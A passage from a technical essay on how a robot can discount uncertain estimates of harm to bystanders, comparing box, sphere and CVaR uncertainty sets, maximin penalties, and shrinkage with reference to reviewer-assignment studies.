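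More data can fix the problem if the robot can get it. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so about 44% more observations of Carl would reduce his margin from 6 to 5 and bring his raised estimate level with Dina's. But if the robot has no data on somebody, that person's raised estimate is the cap r on every route. All the routes then have the same maximin penalty, and the robot can't use what it knows about everyone else to choose between them.

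### How wrong the estimates can be together

The uncertainty set here is a set of possible true losses, and the robot scores each action by the worst case in it. A separate margin for each loss makes the set a box, and in its worst case every loss is at its upper limit at once. If all n margins equal ε, the total rises by nε.

Cousins, Payan and Zick (2023), in *Into the Unknown*, study such sets for assigning reviewers to conference papers using noisy scores of how well they match. They call boxes "unnecessarily pessimistic" because the scores are very unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. They also consider spheres and ellipsoids, which limit the combined size of the errors.

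If the errors lie within a sphere of radius ε, their squares add up to at most ε². The sum of the errors is largest when each error is ε/√n, which adds n · ε/√n = ε√n to the total. For a hundred people, that is 10ε, compared with 100ε for the box. A maximum rises by ε in both cases, because the sphere also allows the whole error to fall on the person with the largest estimate.

The comparison assumes that the sphere's radius equals the box's margin. But a sphere that is likely to contain all the true losses needs a radius that grows with the number of people. The next table gives illustrative values for how much each method adds if it has to hold with 95% probability for one action, assuming independent normal errors with σ = 1.

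| Method | Added to total, 10 people | Added to total, 100 people | Added to maximum, 10 people | Added to maximum, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box containing all the losses | 25.8 | 329 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Sphere containing all the losses | 13.5 | 112 | 4.3 | 11.2 |
| Margin for that penalty alone | 5.2 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A sphere that contains all the losses is less pessimistic than the box for a total, but more pessimistic for a maximum. Neither the sphere nor the box is close to the last row. To get the √n growth, the designer has to protect only the total instead of containing every loss, which takes a sphere of radius 1.64 for any number of people. With a hundred people, that sphere would almost never contain all the true losses, but the guarantee for the total would still hold.

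These figures depend on the errors being independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the total for a hundred people is 33, so the margin in the last row rises from 16 to 54. If all the errors are identical, it rises to 164, the same as letting every loss be 1.64 too low at once. A box is therefore reasonable for a robot whose errors nearly all come from one shared mistake. An ellipsoid can represent cases in between, because the designer can stretch it in the directions where errors tend to occur together.

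Cousins and colleagues also prove that a spherical set doesn't change which assignment has the highest total score. Every assignment uses the same number of reviewers, so the worst case lowers all the totals equally. Planning for the worst case changes the choice only if some scores are more uncertain than others. A robot's routes can have different numbers of people on them, and then even equal uncertainty makes a crowded route look worse.

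### The maximum as a pessimistic weighted sum

A maximin penalty already takes a worst case over people before the designer adds any margins. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, derives it from a game based on Rawls. One player designs a world, and an opponent then decides which of its inhabitants that player will become. The opponent picks whoever is worst off, so the first player does best by making the worst-off person's position as good as possible.

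In a more general version, the opponent chooses weights w_i that add up to 1, and the designer receives the weighted sum of everyone's losses. A weighted sum with such weights can't exceed the largest loss, and it equals the largest loss when all the weight is on the person who loses most. So

max over w of Σ w_i L_i = max_i L_i

If the opponent has to use fixed, known weights, the result is an ordinary weighted sum. The weighted sum becomes a maximum when the designer knows nothing about the weights and prepares for the worst. This fits the problem in *Be Considerate*, where suitable caring coefficients may be hard to find.

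If a designer knows that each person's weight is at least a fraction γ of a known value, Cousins shows that the worst case is γ times the known weighted average plus (1 − γ) times the maximum. With equal known weights and γ = 0.5, the true penalty would be 0.5 for the main street and 2.2 for the alley. If the designer knows the list of weights but not who has which, the worst case gives the largest weight to the largest loss, the second largest weight to the second largest loss, and so on. For example, if three weights are one third and the rest are zero, the worst case is the average of the three largest losses.

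Adding margins to the losses under a maximin penalty applies pessimism twice, once to whose loss counts and once to how large it is. For ten unharmed residents, the expected value of the estimated average loss is 0. Taking the worst weights raises this to 1.54, and adding the box margin from the table raises it to 4.1, which is more than the delivery is worth.

Whether adding a pessimistic margin to maximin is a mistake depends on why the designer chose maximin. If the designer chose it as a precaution against uncertainty, a margin would repeat that precaution. A designer who believes that the worst-off person should come first has a moral reason for maximin, as Cousins stresses, but still doesn't know the true losses. A margin would then address that separate problem, although it would have to be small enough to leave the robot useful.

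### Tests on reviewer assignments

The best available comparison of cautious sums with cautious minimums comes from reviewer assignment. In *Fair and Welfare-Efficient Constrained Multi-matchings under Uncertainty*, Lobo, Payan and colleagues (2024) used bids from the 2015, 2016 and 2021 AAMAS conferences on autonomous agents, in which reviewers had marked papers "yes," "maybe" or "no." The researchers predicted the missing bids and then assigned reviewers to papers. The papers correspond to bystanders, except that they gain value from a good match rather than losing value from harm.

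Lobo and colleagues compared utilitarian welfare, which is the total value of all the matches, with group-egalitarian welfare, which is the average value in the worst-off of four groups of papers. For each goal, they made two cautious assignments and an ordinary one based on the predictions. Of the cautious assignments, the robust one maximized welfare in the worst case of an uncertainty set that had a 70% chance of containing the true values. The other maximized the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here was the average welfare over the worst 1% of possible outcomes.

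This CVaR averages over outcomes, unlike the CVaR that averages over the people with the largest losses. For a total with normal errors, Lobo and colleagues give an exact formula. In terms of losses, it is

CVaR of total = estimated total + c · (standard error of total)

where c is 2.67 for the worst 1% of outcomes. For a hundred people with independent errors and σ = 1, it adds 26.7, so it has the √n growth of a margin set for the total alone. The CVaR of a maximum generally requires simulation. The designer draws many possible sets of losses, takes the largest loss in each, and averages the worst 1% of the results. If the estimates for ten residents were all exactly zero, this would give a penalty of about 3.4.

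In the main tests, which treated each bid as simply positive or negative, the CVaR assignments had almost the same value as the ordinary ones. The robust assignments lost much more. The table shows how much of the best predicted welfare they kept, averaged over five random samples of each dataset.

| Conference | Robust utilitarian, total | Robust utilitarian, worst group | Robust egalitarian, total | Robust egalitarian, worst group |
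|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 92% | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| 2016 | 91% | 87% | 76% | 66% |
| 2021 | 85% | 69% | 48% | 32% |

On all three datasets, the robust egalitarian assignment had lower predicted welfare for the worst-off group than the robust utilitarian one, while both had the same worst-case welfare for that group. One likely reason is that a minimum depends only on the worst group in the worst case, so many assignments can tie on it, including some that are poor in every likelier case.

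The difference was smaller when Lobo and colleagues used normally distributed errors and numerical scores for the bids. The robust utilitarian assignments kept 81–86% of the total and the robust egalitarian ones kept 70–75%, while the worst-off group did about equally well under both.

It is harder to tell how much protection the robust assignments gave. With positive-or-negative bids, the ordinary assignments had a worst-case total of zero in every test, yet their average over the worst 1% of outcomes (CVaR) was close to the best possible. The CVaR calculation assumed that errors in different matches were independent and so mostly canceled, while the robust method allowed them to combine in the most harmful way. With numerical scores, the ordinary utilitarian assignments kept 47–61% of the best worst-case total, and the ordinary egalitarian ones kept 24–42%. The apparent danger of ignoring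 uncertainty therefore depended heavily on the uncertainty set. Lobo and colleagues also had no record of the matches' actual quality.

CVaR became more useful when the simulated values had a long tail of bad outcomes. Measured by the average over the worst 30% of outcomes, the ordinary assignment scored 1.56 and the CVaR assignment 1.64 when the tail was short, compared with 0.82 and 1.28 when it was longest. The robust assignment did worst throughout, scoring 1.01 with the short tail and 0.52 with the longest, because its uncertainty set assumed normal errors and didn't account for the tail. For a robot, the equivalent of a long tail would be rare but severe losses.

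Lobo and colleagues did not test an objective based on the welfare of the worst-off individual paper. They explain that with many papers and substantial uncertainty, some paper will have a worst-case value of zero under any assignment. Every assignment then scores zero, so the minimum can't be used to rank them. A maximin penalty with margins has the same problem in a crowd, where someone's loss, once the margin is added, may be close to the cap on every route.

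Averaging losses within groups makes errors partly cancel, but it can also hide an individual's loss. Suppose a hundred residents form four groups of 25, and one resident loses 5. That group's average loss rises by 0.2, which equals the standard error of the average when σ = 1.

### Modeling the noise explicitly

Some of the excess caution comes from treating noisy data as exact. Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, start from a standard robust method that optimizes for the worst probability distribution within a set distance of the data. Their version includes a distribution of true values only if adding the known noise to it would produce a distribution within that distance of the data.

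They prove that if the noisy measurements are right on average, their version guarantees at least as much expected utility as the standard method at the same distance. Their utility function is concave, so random variation lowers its average. The standard method counts measurement noise as variation in the true values, so it overestimates that variation. Their theorem doesn't cover a maximum over people, but the same reasoning should apply, because noise raises the average of a convex penalty.

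The advantage can disappear if the noise is biased. Hsieh and Gan show that a large enough bias can make their version more conservative than the standard one. The designer also has to know the noise distribution, which is realistic for a calibrated sensor but less so for guesses about what strangers value.

In their numerical example, a base station divides its transmission power among regular, VIP and high-demand users. The version that modeled the noise always had the higher guaranteed value, although they did not test whether users got better service. Preparing for distributions further from the data also moved the allocation away from high-demand users and toward an equal split, much as a preference for fairness would, even when the objective was only the total.

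### Raising or shrinking a poorly known loss

Shrinkage and added margins both change the noisiest estimates most, but only shrinkage can lower an estimate. The table applies both corrections to the estimates for Carl and Dina, assuming margins of 1.64 standard errors and true losses with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Treatment | Carl | Dina |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1 | 5 |
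| After shrinkage | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Original estimate plus margin | 7 | 6 |
| Shrunk estimate plus new margin | 4.7 | 5.7 |

The last row combines the two. Knowing what losses are typical makes very large ones less plausible for Carl, so his margin falls from 6 to 2.9. Dina is again the worst off, and the robot still allows for error in both estimates. If severe losses are more common than the designer assumes, the combined estimate for Carl is too low.

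The two corrections also rest on different assumptions about how bad each kind of error is. Shrinkage minimizes the average squared error, so it treats an estimate that is 1 too high as equally bad as one that is 1 too low. A margin makes sense if underestimates are worse. If underestimating the loss by one unit is c times as bad as overestimating it by one unit, raising the estimate slightly is worthwhile as long as c times the probability that it is too low exceeds the probability that it is too high. The best estimate is therefore the one that the true loss falls below with probability c/(1 + c), so a 95% bound is right when c = 19.

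A designer should check that the losses don't already include this difference. If one unit of loss is as bad as losing one unit of task reward, as in the delivery example, then a severe injury already has a large loss, and adding a margin because injuries are severe would count their severity twice. A margin is better justified if the designer doesn't trust the estimates of how likely severe losses are, or believes the units understate how much worse it is to cause harm than to fail to deliver.

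Margins that must hold for everyone at once imply a much larger c. With ten residents and two routes, each margin may fail only 0.25% of the time, so c is 399. With a hundred residents, c rises to about 4,000, even though underestimating one person's loss is no worse when more people are present.
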